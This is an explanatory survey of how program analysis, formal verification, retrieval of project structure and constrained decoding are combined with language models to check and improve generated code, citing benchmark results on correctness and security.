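# Combining program analysis and formal methods with large language models for software engineering

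## What program analysis is and why generated code needs it

Program analysis means examining computer programs to find out how they behave. It is mostly automatic, with one program reading or running another and reporting problems. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (Wang, Ni et al., 2025) distinguishes static analysis, which examines a program without running it, from dynamic analysis, which observes it as it runs. Many tools combine the two. Formal methods are the mathematical part of the field. Their users state in logic what a program must do and then prove that it does so.

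Large language models now write much of the code that these tools examine. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. These agents are language models with tools for reading and editing files and running commands. The paper adds that Google reports that agents generate 75% of its new code, while developers review a shrinking share of such changes.

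### How a language model writes code

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. From all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it, and the cycle starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole program is the product of these steps:

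P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

After `return sum(xs) /` the token `len` scores high, because that continuation is common in the code from which the model learned.

Nothing in this loop parses the program, runs it or compares it with the user's request. Further training on code that passed tests makes working programs more likely but does not guarantee them. *Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps* (Du, Wang and Wang, 2025) attributes the resulting errors to models processing code as a sequence of tokens and disregarding its structure. These errors range from broken syntax, which any compiler catches, to wrong algorithms and security holes, which can be found only by reasoning about the program's behaviour. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) adds that code is harder to check during generation because it is incomplete.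 If the code so far has read untrusted input but not cleaned it, the cleaning step may be missing or may come later.

### How often generated code fails

How much generated code compiles depends heavily on the model. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, gave 699 C programming tasks to 16 models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. Given one attempt and no access to a compiler, the weakest model produced code that compiled 2.9% of the time and the strongest 92.0%. The mistakes are often elementary. Pato Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Missing imports made up 56.6% of the compilation errors in C++, and mismatched types 43.4% of those in Rust. Most of the models in that study were small or are now old, and one of the larger ones, GPT-oss:120b,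 missed an import in C++ only once.

Agents that can rebuild and correct their work seldom deliver code that does not compile, but code that compiles may still not do its job. In *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a benchmark of app development for an open-source operating system, an agent running on eight different models delivered projects that built in 94.77% to 100% of cases, but completed only 48.36% to 58.39% of the 153 tasks when automatic tests installed each app and tried the requested feature. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, found a smaller gap in code for industrial controllers, where 83.99% of outcomes compiled and 72.07% behaved correctly. When models wrote the code directly, the gap was 3.67 percentage points for the shortest programs and 24.07 for the longest.

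Frontier models do better on single functions. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 87.1% of attempts to implement functions for finite element analysis, a numerical method engineers use to compute quantities such as stress in a structure. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 82.4%.

Pass rates like these can overstate how often the code is correct, because the tests are incomplete. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor examined patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from software projects. The auditor wrote new tests to distinguish each patch from the reference fix, and these overturned 26.8% of the patches, though some of those may have been valid alternatives. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a similar effort, SWE-ABS, whose strengthened tests rejected 2,184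 of 11,041 passing patches. Before making that count, its researchers found 53 tasks in which the new tests required some peculiarity of the reference fix, and revised or removed them.

Generated code also fails in working projects. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026), 72.36% of builds succeeded when the agent Claude Code proposed changes that did not touch the build configuration. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked agents' changes after developers had accepted them and found that 4.5% needed a verified fix within 30 days. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects.

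Security is worse, and a user who only checks that the program works will not notice. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) ran 380,800 short programs from 32 models against both a functional test and an attack. For the newest flagship in each of seven model families, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of programs worked but were insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. Six frontier agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was also secure on only 25.1% of tasks. The benchmark favours hard cases, so these results don't estimate the rate for everyday code, but they do show how little functional tests reveal about security. On a task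 that asked for a service to import uploaded archives, Kimi K3's version passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because its file loader let an upload create objects of any class.

The code already in a project also affects whether the code an agent adds is secure. Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects, varying only whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. 91.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts built and withstood the exploit when the similar code had the check, compared with 42.0% when it didn't. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points.

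All these rates depend on an oracle, the independent test or judge that decides whether a program is correct or secure. Scoring security alone is misleading because a program that does nothing is hard to exploit, so *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, recommends scoring functionality and security together. Even then, testing with exploits can prove that a program has a vulnerability but not that it has none, because a different attack might succeed.

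### Soundness, completeness and Rice's theorem

A checker is sound if it accepts only programs that have the property it checks, so it misses no violations, and complete if it accepts every program that has the property, so it raises no false alarms. Static analysers report problems as alerts, each pointing to a line of code and a rule. An alert about correct code is a false positive.

For nearly every question worth asking about programs, no checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It says that if a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

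No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will divide by zero. Suppose one could. For any program P that contains no division, we could write a new program that runs P and then computes 1/0. The new program divides by zero exactly when P finishes, so the checker would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Excluding division does not make the problem easier, because repeated subtraction can replace division.

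The designer of an automatic analyser therefore has to accept that it will miss some bugs, raise some false alarms, or on some programs run forever or report "unknown". The theorem still allows perfect answers about particular programs and about restricted languages, such as those without unbounded loops. It also allows people to supply proofs that no algorithm would reliably find.

### One function, nine kinds of tool

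The table lists tools roughly in order of how much they can establish, from weakest to strongest. Tests and fuzzing don't fit this order because they can check any behaviour, but only on the inputs they run. Times vary greatly with program size.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Source text | A syntax tree or a syntax error | Milliseconds |
| Type checker | Syntax tree and type annotations | Acceptance or type errors | Seconds, plus the work of annotating |
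| Pattern-based analyser | Syntax tree and rules | Alerts | Seconds to minutes, plus sorting out false positives |
| Data-flow and taint analysis | Code, with lists of sources and sinks | Paths from a source to a sink | Minutes to hours, plus upkeep of the lists |
| Abstract interpretation | Code and a way of approximating values | Proof that a kind of error cannot occur, or alerts | Minutes to hours, plus expert tuning |
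| Tests and fuzzing | A program that runs, inputs and an oracle | Failing inputs | Writing tests; hours or days of machine time for fuzzing |
| Symbolic execution | Code and a limit on paths | A concrete input for each path reached | Solver time, which can double with each branch |
| Program verifier | Code, specification and annotations | A proof, an unproved condition or a timeout | Skilled work on the annotations |
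| Proof assistant | A formal model, a theorem and a proof | A checked theorem | The most labour; proofs can be far longer than the code |

A two-line Python function is enough to show how they differ:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The parser turns this text into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents a program as a tree of its grammatical parts and drops layout and punctuation:

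```
function: average
├── parameter: xs
└── return
    └── divide
        ├── call: sum
        │   └── argument: xs
        └── call: len
            └── argument: xs
```

The parser accepts the function because it is grammatical. A type checker, which works up the tree and tests whether the kinds of value fit together, accepts it too. If the programmer declares `xs` to be a list of numbers, `sum(xs)` is a number, `len(xs)` is a whole number, and dividing one by the other gives a number. The usual types do not distinguish an empty list of numbers from any other list of numbers.

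A pattern-based analyser compares the tree with a list of suspicious patterns. One rule might flag any division by `len(...)` without a length check before it. That rule would catch the bug in `average`, but it would also flag the function in a program that never passes it an empty list. It would miss the same bug if the programmer first wrote `n = len(xs)` and then divided by `n`. Matching raw text is even less reliable. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite the tests that came with the vulnerabilities they studied, because many inspected the source text and a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comments.

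Data-flow analysis works despite the renaming. It builds a graph of the order in which statements can run, then passes facts such as "`n` holds the length of `xs`" along its edges until the facts stop changing. Taint analysis, the version that security teams use most, checks whether untrusted input (a source) can reach a dangerous operation (a sink) without passing through a step that makes it harmless. Santos de Moura and colleagues saw models from every family write messages (the source) into a log (the sink) without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. For `average`, the analysis can follow a list from a web request into the divisor, but it raises an alert only if someone has listed division as a sink. Rules also miss weaknesses in practice. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on code by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in which the analyser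 CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

Abstract interpretation runs the program on approximations of its values. In interval analysis, the simplest kind, each number becomes a range that contains every value it could take. If a program divides by the length of a list, the range for the length is [0, ∞), which contains 0, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero. If the programmer adds a line that handles the empty list separately, the range on the remaining path shrinks to [1, ∞) and the report disappears. The analysis is sound as long as every range covers all possible values, but it can produce false positives. For example, if k is a whole number between −3 and 2 and the program divides by 2k + 1, the range for the divisor is [−5, 5]. The analyser reports a possible division by zero because this range contains 0, even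 though 2k + 1 is always odd and so never 0.

Tests run the program itself. For the input `[1, 2, 3]`, `average` returns the expected answer, 2, so the test passes. Fuzzing runs a program on very many generated inputs to find crashes. A fuzzer will soon try the empty list, which makes Python stop with a division error. The fuzzer reports the crashing input, which proves that the crash is real. Errors that cause no crash are harder to catch. Given two copies of 10³⁰⁸, `average` returns infinity because their sum exceeds the largest number that the machine format can hold, and a fuzzer that looks only for crashes misses this error.

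What a test observes matters as much as its inputs. An industrial controller repeats a cycle of reading inputs and setting outputs, and Chen and colleagues compared the outputs with those of a reference program after every cycle. Checking only the last cycle would have missed 98 of the 157 failures. Testing also requires good tests, and models differ in how well they write them. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* counted a generated test as a success if it accepted the correct program and rejected every faulty version prepared for it. GPT-6 Astra's tests met that standard 82.6% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1's 49.9%, although Fable was better at writing the functions.

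Symbolic execution replaces concrete inputs with symbols and records the conditions under which each path runs. For `average`, it represents the length as n, with n ≥ 0, and checks whether n can be 0 at the division. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The solver returns n = 0, which corresponds to the empty list, so nobody has to guess the input. The difficulty is the number of paths, since twenty independent branches in a row give 2²⁰, or about a million. Livshits argues that every search for bugs, including one by an AI attacker, meets some form of this explosion, so failing to find a bug often means only that the search did not reach it.

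A program verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, covers all inputs at once. It turns annotated code into formulas and has an SMT solver check them. The annotations include a specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must do. The verifier rejects `average` because it cannot prove that the list's length n, which may be any integer n ≥ 0, is never 0. The programmer can then add the precondition n > 0, which must hold before each call. A postcondition states what the function guarantees on return, in this case that the result times n equals the sum. The precondition makes the division safe, but the verifier must now prove that the list is not empty wherever `average` is called. Functions with loops usually need further annotations, called loop invariants.

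In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, people or programs write out the proof and a small kernel checks every step. This works for almost any mathematical statement, for instance that the average of a non-empty list lies between its smallest and largest elements. But the proof applies to the real program only if the formal model matches the program's behavior. Lean's standard division defines any number divided by zero as zero. A direct translation of `average` into Lean therefore returns 0 for the empty list, and "the average times the length equals the sum" is provable for every list, since 0 × 0 = 0. The proof is correct, but the Python function still crashes on an empty list. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold, including the specification, the model of the machine, the checker and any unverified compiler.

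None of these tools can determine whether the user wanted an error or a zero for the empty list. Reasonable programmers have disagreed about how to handle this case: the `mean` function in Python's statistics library raises an error, the numerical library NumPy returns a "not a number" value with a warning, and the database language SQL returns an empty value. A verifier can enforce any of these choices once somebody has written it down.

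### Two directions of combination

One way to combine models and tools is to use program analysis to support the model, which Du and colleagues argue for at several points. A model can receive syntax trees and graphs as input alongside the text. While the model is generating code, software can block tokens that would break the typing rules. Compilers, analysers and verifiers can then check the code and report the problems they find back to the model. Developers can also use the results from these tools as a training signal.

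Models in turn support analysis by doing work that used to need an expert. Wang and colleagues describe systems in which a model proposes the sources and sinks for taint analysis or filters out false positives. Models can also write test inputs, loop invariants and proofs, and they have some ability to find flaws in code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

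Livshits objects to using one probabilistic system to check another, because both can miss rare and valuable bugs. The strength of this objection depends on whether something else catches the model's mistakes. If a model gets a step of a proof wrong, the proof checker's kernel rejects the proof and the user loses some time, but if it dismisses a genuine alert as a false positive and nobody looks again, the vulnerability stays in the released software.

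## Using syntax trees and program graphs as input to the model

Before a model extends existing code, a parser or analyser can help by making explicit the structure that the source text only implies. For example, if three classes in a project each have a function called `draw`, the function that a call reaches depends on the rules of the language, not just the name.

*FlowPlan* (2026) defines several kinds of graph that tools use besides syntax trees. A call graph has an edge from each function to every function it may call. A control-flow graph represents the possible execution orders, and data-flow analysis works on this graph. A data-flow graph connects each place that sets a value to the places that use it. A program dependence graph connects each statement to the statements that set its values and to the conditions that decide whether it runs.

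Until about 2024, much of the research built trees and graphs into the model itself. Developers of coding tools now mostly leave the model unchanged and use these structures to choose which parts of a project to give it.

### Structure inside the model

code2vec, which Uri Alon and colleagues published in 2019, represented a function by paths through its syntax tree. Each path connects two leaves. In the tree for `average`, one path starts at the `xs` inside `sum`, climbs to the division and descends through `len` to the other `xs`. It records that both sides of the division depend on the same list, however the programmer laid out the code. The model turned each path and the names at its ends into a list of numbers, learned how much weight each path deserved, and added them up into one list for the whole function. From this it predicted the function's name. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025),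 in *cAST*, credit code2vec and its successor code2seq with outperforming models that read only tokens. But code2vec could only label code, not write it.

GraphCodeBERT (2021) added data flow to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer computes a representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens, and its attention mechanism sets how much comes from each. GraphCodeBERT took in the code followed by a list of its variables. Attention between variables was limited to pairs connected by a data-flow edge. If a programmer writes `n = len(xs)` and then divides by `n`, one edge connects the second `n` to the first and another connects the first `n` to `xs`. During training the model also had to restore hidden edges. Its developers reported gains in code search, detection of duplicate code, translation and repair.

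AST-T5 (2024) took plain text as input and used the syntax tree only to prepare the training data. As Du and colleagues describe, it split long files into training segments at the points that broke up the least structure. It also hid complete branches of the tree for the model to restore, such as `len(xs)`, where ordinary training might hide `) / le`. The method improved translation between programming languages, and the finished model needed no parser.

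Other models write grammar rules instead of text. To produce `sum(xs) / len(xs)`, a system such as TranX (2018) first picks the rule "an expression can be one expression divided by another", then picks a rule for each side, and continues until only names are left to fill in. The result always parses because every step follows the grammar. GrammarCoder (2025) applied the idea to models with over a billion parameters and reported better results on short Python problems than with ordinary tokens. Developers can now get the same guarantee from an ordinary model by blocking invalid tokens as it writes, which removes one reason to replace tokens with grammar rules.

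General models trained on plain text overtook nearly all of these systems. A model that takes trees or graphs as input can learn only from code that parses, in languages for which someone has connected a parser. A text model can also learn from code fragments, error messages, documentation and programmers' discussions, and it can follow a request in English, which code2vec could not. Because all this material is text, developers could keep adding data and computing power. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that large models can often pick up structure from raw text. But the text models were also far larger, so their success does not prove that structure is useless as an input. Research on the question continues, for instance in *Deep Graph-Language Fusion for Structure-Aware Code Generation* (2026).

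### Whether models recover the structure themselves

If general models work out a program's structure for themselves, they might also be able to write it down. Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, tested this on Java and C/C++ code. They asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini for syntax trees, call graphs and data-flow graphs, and compared the answers with the output of established tools. They also trained CodeLlama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on the same tasks. For trees, the score measures how similar the model's text is to the tool's. For graphs, it is the number of connections in both answers divided by the number in either, so 1 is a perfect match. The scores for GPT-4o mini and Gemini come from prompts that included an example.

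| Structure | Language | GPT-4o mini | Gemini | CodeLlama, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | Java | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Syntax tree | C/C++ | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Call graph | Java | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Call graph | C/C++ | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Data flow | Java | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Data flow | C/C++ | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.12 |

Some failures are more about format than understanding. Without an example, GPT-4o mini tended to wrap a single Java method in an invented class, which lowered its syntax tree score. CodeLlama's 0.91 for Java call graphs also suggests that a model can learn the tool's format. But format can hardly explain why CodeLlama reached only 0.12 on data flow in C/C++ after training on thousands of examples.

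Su and McMillan then tested whether practice at static analysis makes a model better at programming. They fine-tuned CodeLlama and Jam, a model with 350 million parameters, on one of the analysis tasks before training them to summarise, translate or generate code. In most cases the extra step made no difference. Four of the 24 comparisons with models that had skipped it showed a statistically significant gain, where chance alone would produce about one. The clearest gain was in generating Java, where training on data flow raised CodeLlama's score on BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference answer, from 31.4 to 34.2. Training on call graphs instead lowered the score to 28.9.

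All four models were small or are now old, and stronger ones would probably score higher. The indirect evidence from 2026 does not suggest that the weakness has gone. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) gave models a grammar in the prompt and asked them to turn instructions into code that followed it. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote valid code 40.0% of the time, and 47.5% of that valid code had the right meaning. In a test with increasingly deep nesting, the share of valid programs with the right meaning fell from 92.8% to 5.0%.

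Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, set a task closer to drawing a call graph. Claude Opus 4.8, which could search the text and read files, had to list every call to a given function in Requests, a popular Python library. Across five functions, it found an average of 67% of the calls on the reference list, and 24% of the calls it listed were wrong. The model is much stronger than those of 2025, and it had probably seen this small library in training.

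### Completing a call to a function in another file

A model that cannot reliably reconstruct the structure of a project may still write good code if it sees the right lines. Suppose a project has its own version of `average`, which makes the caller say what to return for an empty list:

```python
# stats.py
def average(xs, *, if_empty):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else if_empty
```

In another file, a programmer has started a call:

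```python
# report.py
from stats import average

def mean_delay(delays):
    return average(
```

If the model sees only `report.py`, the most likely continuation is `average(delays)`, because most functions of that name take a single list. The line parses and looks right, but Python raises an error whenever it runs, because the required argument `if_empty` is missing. If the prompt also contains the signature `def average(xs, *, if_empty)`, the model can write `average(delays, if_empty=0)`, which works. The signature does not show whether the report should give a mean delay of 0 when there are no trains. If the other calls in the project all pass `None`, they might indicate that 0 is the wrong value.

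*STALL+* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in which a Python program had to create a `RabbitClient` object and pass it a function for handling incoming messages. When the prompt contained a similar call from elsewhere in the project, the model copied that call and passed the wrong function. The model chose the right function when the prompt listed the parameters that `RabbitClient` takes.

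Liu and colleagues' method parses the current file, finds its import statements and looks up the imported files. It collects class names, variable names and function signatures from those files, without the function bodies, and puts the list ahead of the unfinished code. They tested it on lines that depend on other files, counting only exact reproductions of the original line. With the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, the success rate rose from 9.0% to 27.8% in Python and from 26.7% to 44.2% in Java. Providing only a list of the names valid at that point raised it to 24.8% and 38.7%, so most of the benefit came from the names alone. Adding similar code from the project and a final check by an analyser brought the rates to 34.7% and 52.1%. The true rates are higher, because exact matching rejects correct lines that are written differently from the original.

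### Ways of selecting what the model reads

Following imports works when the file lists its dependencies. Developers use other methods for requests in plain English and for projects with thousands of files.

**Chunks.** Many retrieval systems cut files into chunks in advance and fetch the ones that most resemble the request. If they cut after a fixed number of lines, they can separate a function from its return statement. Zhang and colleagues show a model that then guesses wrongly what the function returns. Their method, cAST, cuts along the syntax tree:

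1. Parse the file with tree-sitter, a library that has parsers for most popular languages.
2. Go through the top-level parts of the file, such as imports, functions and classes, and add each to the current chunk while there is room. Only characters other than white space count towards the limit.
3. If the next part does not fit, close the chunk and start a new one.
4. If a part is too big for any chunk, as a long class may be, go down one level in the tree and treat its components in the same way.

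Joining the chunks reproduces the original file, so a developer can swap the method into an existing system. On completion tasks, the method raised StarCoder2-7B's test pass rate by an average of 5.5 percentage points. On the 300 real issues of SWE-bench Lite, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate by 0.3 to 2.7 points (at most eight issues), depending on the search model.

A repository map is a table of contents for a project. Xu describes how Aider, an open-source coding assistant, builds one by extracting signatures with tree-sitter and ranking them with a variant of PageRank, Google's method for ordering web pages. An item ranks highly if other highly ranked items refer to it. Aider adds the top signatures to the prompt, up to a set number of tokens. The map would include an `average` function that is widely used, but might omit one that only a single file calls. Aider's documentation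 gives no figures for the map's benefit. Using the map also takes extra computation. Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) dropped Aider from a comparison in *Code Isn't Memory* because it rebuilds its whole prompt at every turn, which prevents the model's provider from reusing earlier computation.

*How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeAnchor, a tool that analyses the code once and writes the connections between its parts into the project's files as comments. Above `average` it would add a line such as `# used by: mean_delay`. An agent that opens the file or searches for either name then sees the connection without a separate query.

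**Language servers.** A language server is the program behind the "go to definition" command in a code editor. It indexes the project and responds to queries about it. Microsoft introduced the Language Server Protocol, a common message format, so that any editor can work with the server for any language, as *SWE-Master* (2026) explains. Agents can send the same messages. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) gives the example of finding where a project defines `getUser`. A text search returns every line that contains the word, while the server returns the location of the definition. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent with six tools that use language servers, two for finding code and four for editing it.

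To complete the call in `report.py`, an agent would ask the server for the definition of `average` and read that line in `stats.py`. It could then ask for all references, to see what other callers pass as `if_empty`. The answers depend on how complete the server's index is. Xu found that one Python server returned just 5 of a function's 15 references. Another returned 1 reference before the tool had opened all the project's source files and 14 afterwards. An agent that gets an incomplete list has no sign that references are missing.

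**Slices.** Program slicing, which the computer scientist Mark Weiser described in 1981, selects the statements that can affect a given value. Suppose the last line of this code divides by zero:

```python
1  total = 0
2  count = 0
3  for x in xs:
4      total = total + x
5      count = count + 1
6  mean = total / count
```

A slicer starts from `count` in line 6 and follows the program dependence graph backwards. Lines 2 and 5 set `count`, and line 3 decides whether line 5 runs, so the slice is lines 2, 3 and 5. A model looking for the cause can skip lines 1 and 4, which only affect `total`. In a long function, or across several, slicing can remove most of the text.

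The closest evidence on whether such links help an agent comes from Lin and colleagues, who tested a version of CodeAnchor with data-flow and configuration links in its comments. With these links, the agent succeeded on 3 of 274 issues in one benchmark and 15 of 500 in another that it otherwise failed, typically where a value passed through several functions. Overall accuracy was no higher than with callers and class relationships, and on the smaller benchmark the agent read 30.5% more tokens than without comments.

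### Structural retrieval compared with text search

Coding agents already navigate projects without these tools by running grep or ripgrep, which print every line containing a given word, and opening the files that look relevant. A structural tool is worth having only if it improves on this method.

Text search is a strong baseline for completing single lines of code. In *Better Call Grep*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp write about ten ripgrep commands based on the unfinished code, then gave it the best matches. The model reproduced 38.6% of Python lines exactly, compared with 15.6% when it saw only the current file. GraphCoder, which selects code by control flow and dependences between statements, reached 19.4%, and RepoFuse, which combines import analysis with a search for similar code, reached 27.5%. In one task, the model had to call `draw()` on a deck of cards.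 A search for `Deck` found the class and examples of its use, while GraphCoder ranked the class ninth and cut off part of it.

The large gains from signatures in STALL+ are compatible with GraphCoder's weak result. The model needs the definition, and the name is usually enough to find it. Text search had more trouble with common names such as `init` and `config`, which match too many lines. It also failed when a class inherited the needed definition from another class, because the unfinished code then did not contain the name to search for.

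Results for whole tasks are mixed. Lin and colleagues and Bhola and colleagues each added structure to an agent while keeping the model and tasks the same. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did the same with CodeGraph, a tool that answers queries from a graph of the project. The table shows the main results from Lin and Bhola, and three of the eight settings that Hu tested.

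| Structure added | Model | Measure | Without | With | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAnchor comments (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-5.1-codex | All functions to change are among the agent's top five, 274 issues | 83.2% | 85.4% | 9.9% more input tokens |
| Project index (Bhola and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Issues resolved, 91 tasks | 41.9% | 50.4% | No significant change |
| CodeGraph in Claude Code (Hu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Issues resolved, 200 tasks | 75.0% | 74.2% | +8.3%, within noise |
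| CodeGraph in Mini-SWE-Agent (Hu and colleagues) | MiniMax-M3 | Issues resolved, 200 tasks | 75.2% | 75.5% | +28.1% |
| CodeGraph in Mini-SWE-Agent (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen-3.5 Plus | Issues resolved, 200 tasks | 67.2% | 72.5% | −3.3%, within noise |

The project index has the best result, but part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. With the index, the first five files the agent turned to included one that needed changing in 84.5% of attempts, compared with 44.3% without it. The improvement was largest when the correct change touched three or more files. OpenCode, an independent agent that used the same model and only text search, reached 75.3%. It resolved 45.3% of the issues, which was not significantly different from the indexed agent's 50.4%. The index also combines the call graph with keyword search and a search by meaning, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of structure.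 Bhola and colleagues work for the company that makes the agent.

CodeGraph did not clearly reduce costs in any of Hu's eight settings, and it clearly raised them in four. In Claude Code, it cut repeated reading of the same code by over 75%, but each CodeGraph answer contained 8 to 17 times as many tokens as an ordinary search result. The agent also stopped handing exploration to a cheaper model. Adding seven written rules to the prompt, such as stating a hypothesis before reading more code, cut costs by 7.9% to 41.7% in six of the eight settings.

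The gain from CodeAnchor's comments was small, but it led to more successful repairs. The comments changed which functions the agent picked on 80 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. A second agent fixed 48 of those 80 with the new choices and 38 with the old ones, a gain of about two percentage points over the whole benchmark. The comments also roughly halved the variation between repeated runs on a set of smaller projects. Lin and colleagues chose comments because agents in a pilot seldom used an optional call-graph tool. They also tested LocAgent, which navigates entirely by graph, and it found all the functions to change on 59.5% of issues, compared with 83.2% for text search.

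How much a language server helps depends on the task and on the names in the code. When an issue already named the function at fault, Xu found that Claude Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens with a language server than with grep, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Only the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saved tokens. When Opus 4.8 had to list every call to a function in Requests, the language server eliminated the wrong answers, but the model still missed about a third of the calls. In Hono, a web framework with functions called `html` and `stream`, about half the places the model listed with grep were wrong. The language server raised the model's combined score for wrong and missed calls from 0.45 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and reduced token use by 12%. These experiments covered only five or six functions per project.

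Text search did better than a language server at renaming functions across several files. Opus 4.8 completed all of Xu's renaming tasks with grep, but 67% with a server that returned only locations and 83% with one that also returned the surrounding lines. In one failure, the program would still have run correctly, but the old name remained in a comment, which a language server ignores because it is not code.

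## Restricting generation to code that parses and type-checks

Giving a model better input makes mistakes less likely, but it can still write `average(delays)` when the function needs a second argument. Constrained decoding intervenes during generation. If the model picks a token after which no valid program is possible, the decoding software blocks that token and picks another. Every program the model finishes then obeys the rule being enforced, which can be a grammar, a type system or something stricter.

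### The decoding loop

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, describe a loop that works for any language L, where L is the set of all valid programs:

```
s = ""                        # or a given start, such as a function header
repeat:
    p = model(prompt + s)     # one probability for every token
    repeat:
        t = sample from p
        if t is the end marker:
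            if s is in L: return s
        else if s + t can still be completed to a program in L:
            leave the inner loop
        p[t] = 0, then rescale p so that it sums to 1
    s = s + t
```

The inner loop needs no further calls to the model, because p already holds a probability for every token. It also cannot get stuck, because if s is an incomplete program that can be completed, some character must come next, and vocabularies include all common characters as single tokens.

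The texts that can still be completed form the prefix language of L:

Lᵖ = { s | there is a text s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }

Inside a Python function, a partial program ending in `return sum(xs) /` is in the prefix language because adding `len(xs)` would complete it. Adding `)` instead gives `return sum(xs) / )`, which is outside the prefix language because no later text can make it valid.

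A token mask holds the result of this test for the whole vocabulary. For an ordinary token t, m(t) is 1 if s followed by t is in Lᵖ and 0 otherwise. For the end marker, m is 1 only if s is already a complete program. With the mask in hand, the software can sample once from the remaining tokens:

q(t | s) = p(t | s) · m(t) / Σᵤ p(u | s) · m(u)

The loop above gives every token the same probability as this formula, but it tests tokens only as they come up.

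An ordinary parser or compiler cannot serve as the test because it checks whether a text is in L, not whether the text could still become a program in L. Python's parser, for example, reports a syntax error for both lines above. Ordinary parsers and compilers become useful only once a line or a whole program is finished.

The guarantee has two practical limits. It covers only programs the model finishes, so if generation runs out of time or tokens, the user gets an incomplete program. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which commercial services did not fully provide when Mündler and colleagues wrote in 2025. Users of those services were limited to the constraints the provider had built in, such as requiring output to follow a given JSON format.

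### Computing masks quickly

Running a parser on every token in a model's vocabulary at each step would slow generation badly, since Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how tools reduce this work. If `xy` is invalid at some point, so is every longer token that starts with `xy`, and the tool can skip them all. A parser also treats many tokens much the same way, such as different variable names.

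An incremental parser saves more time by storing its position instead of rereading the text. It keeps a stack of the constructs that are still open. After `sum((xs[0`, for example, the stack holds two round brackets and a square one. Tools can compute in advance which tokens are valid for a given top of the stack. But a token such as `]))` closes three levels at once, so its validity also depends on entries deeper in the stack. Most tools run the parser on such tokens during generation.

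Li and colleagues removed this remaining work. They proved that, for each token, a finite automaton can recognise the stacks that allow it. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and needs no memory beyond its current state. Their tool, PSC, merges the automata for all tokens into one before generation starts. At each step, it reads the stack once and looks up a precomputed mask. For Java and the Llama 3 vocabulary, this took 2.4 microseconds per token. The fastest existing tool in their tests, LLGuidance, took 1,352 microseconds, and the widely used XGrammar took about 310,000. PSC's preparation took about 8 minutes and 41 GiB of memory for Java and 78 minutes and 255 GiB for SQL, but it is necessary only once for each pair of grammar and vocabulary.

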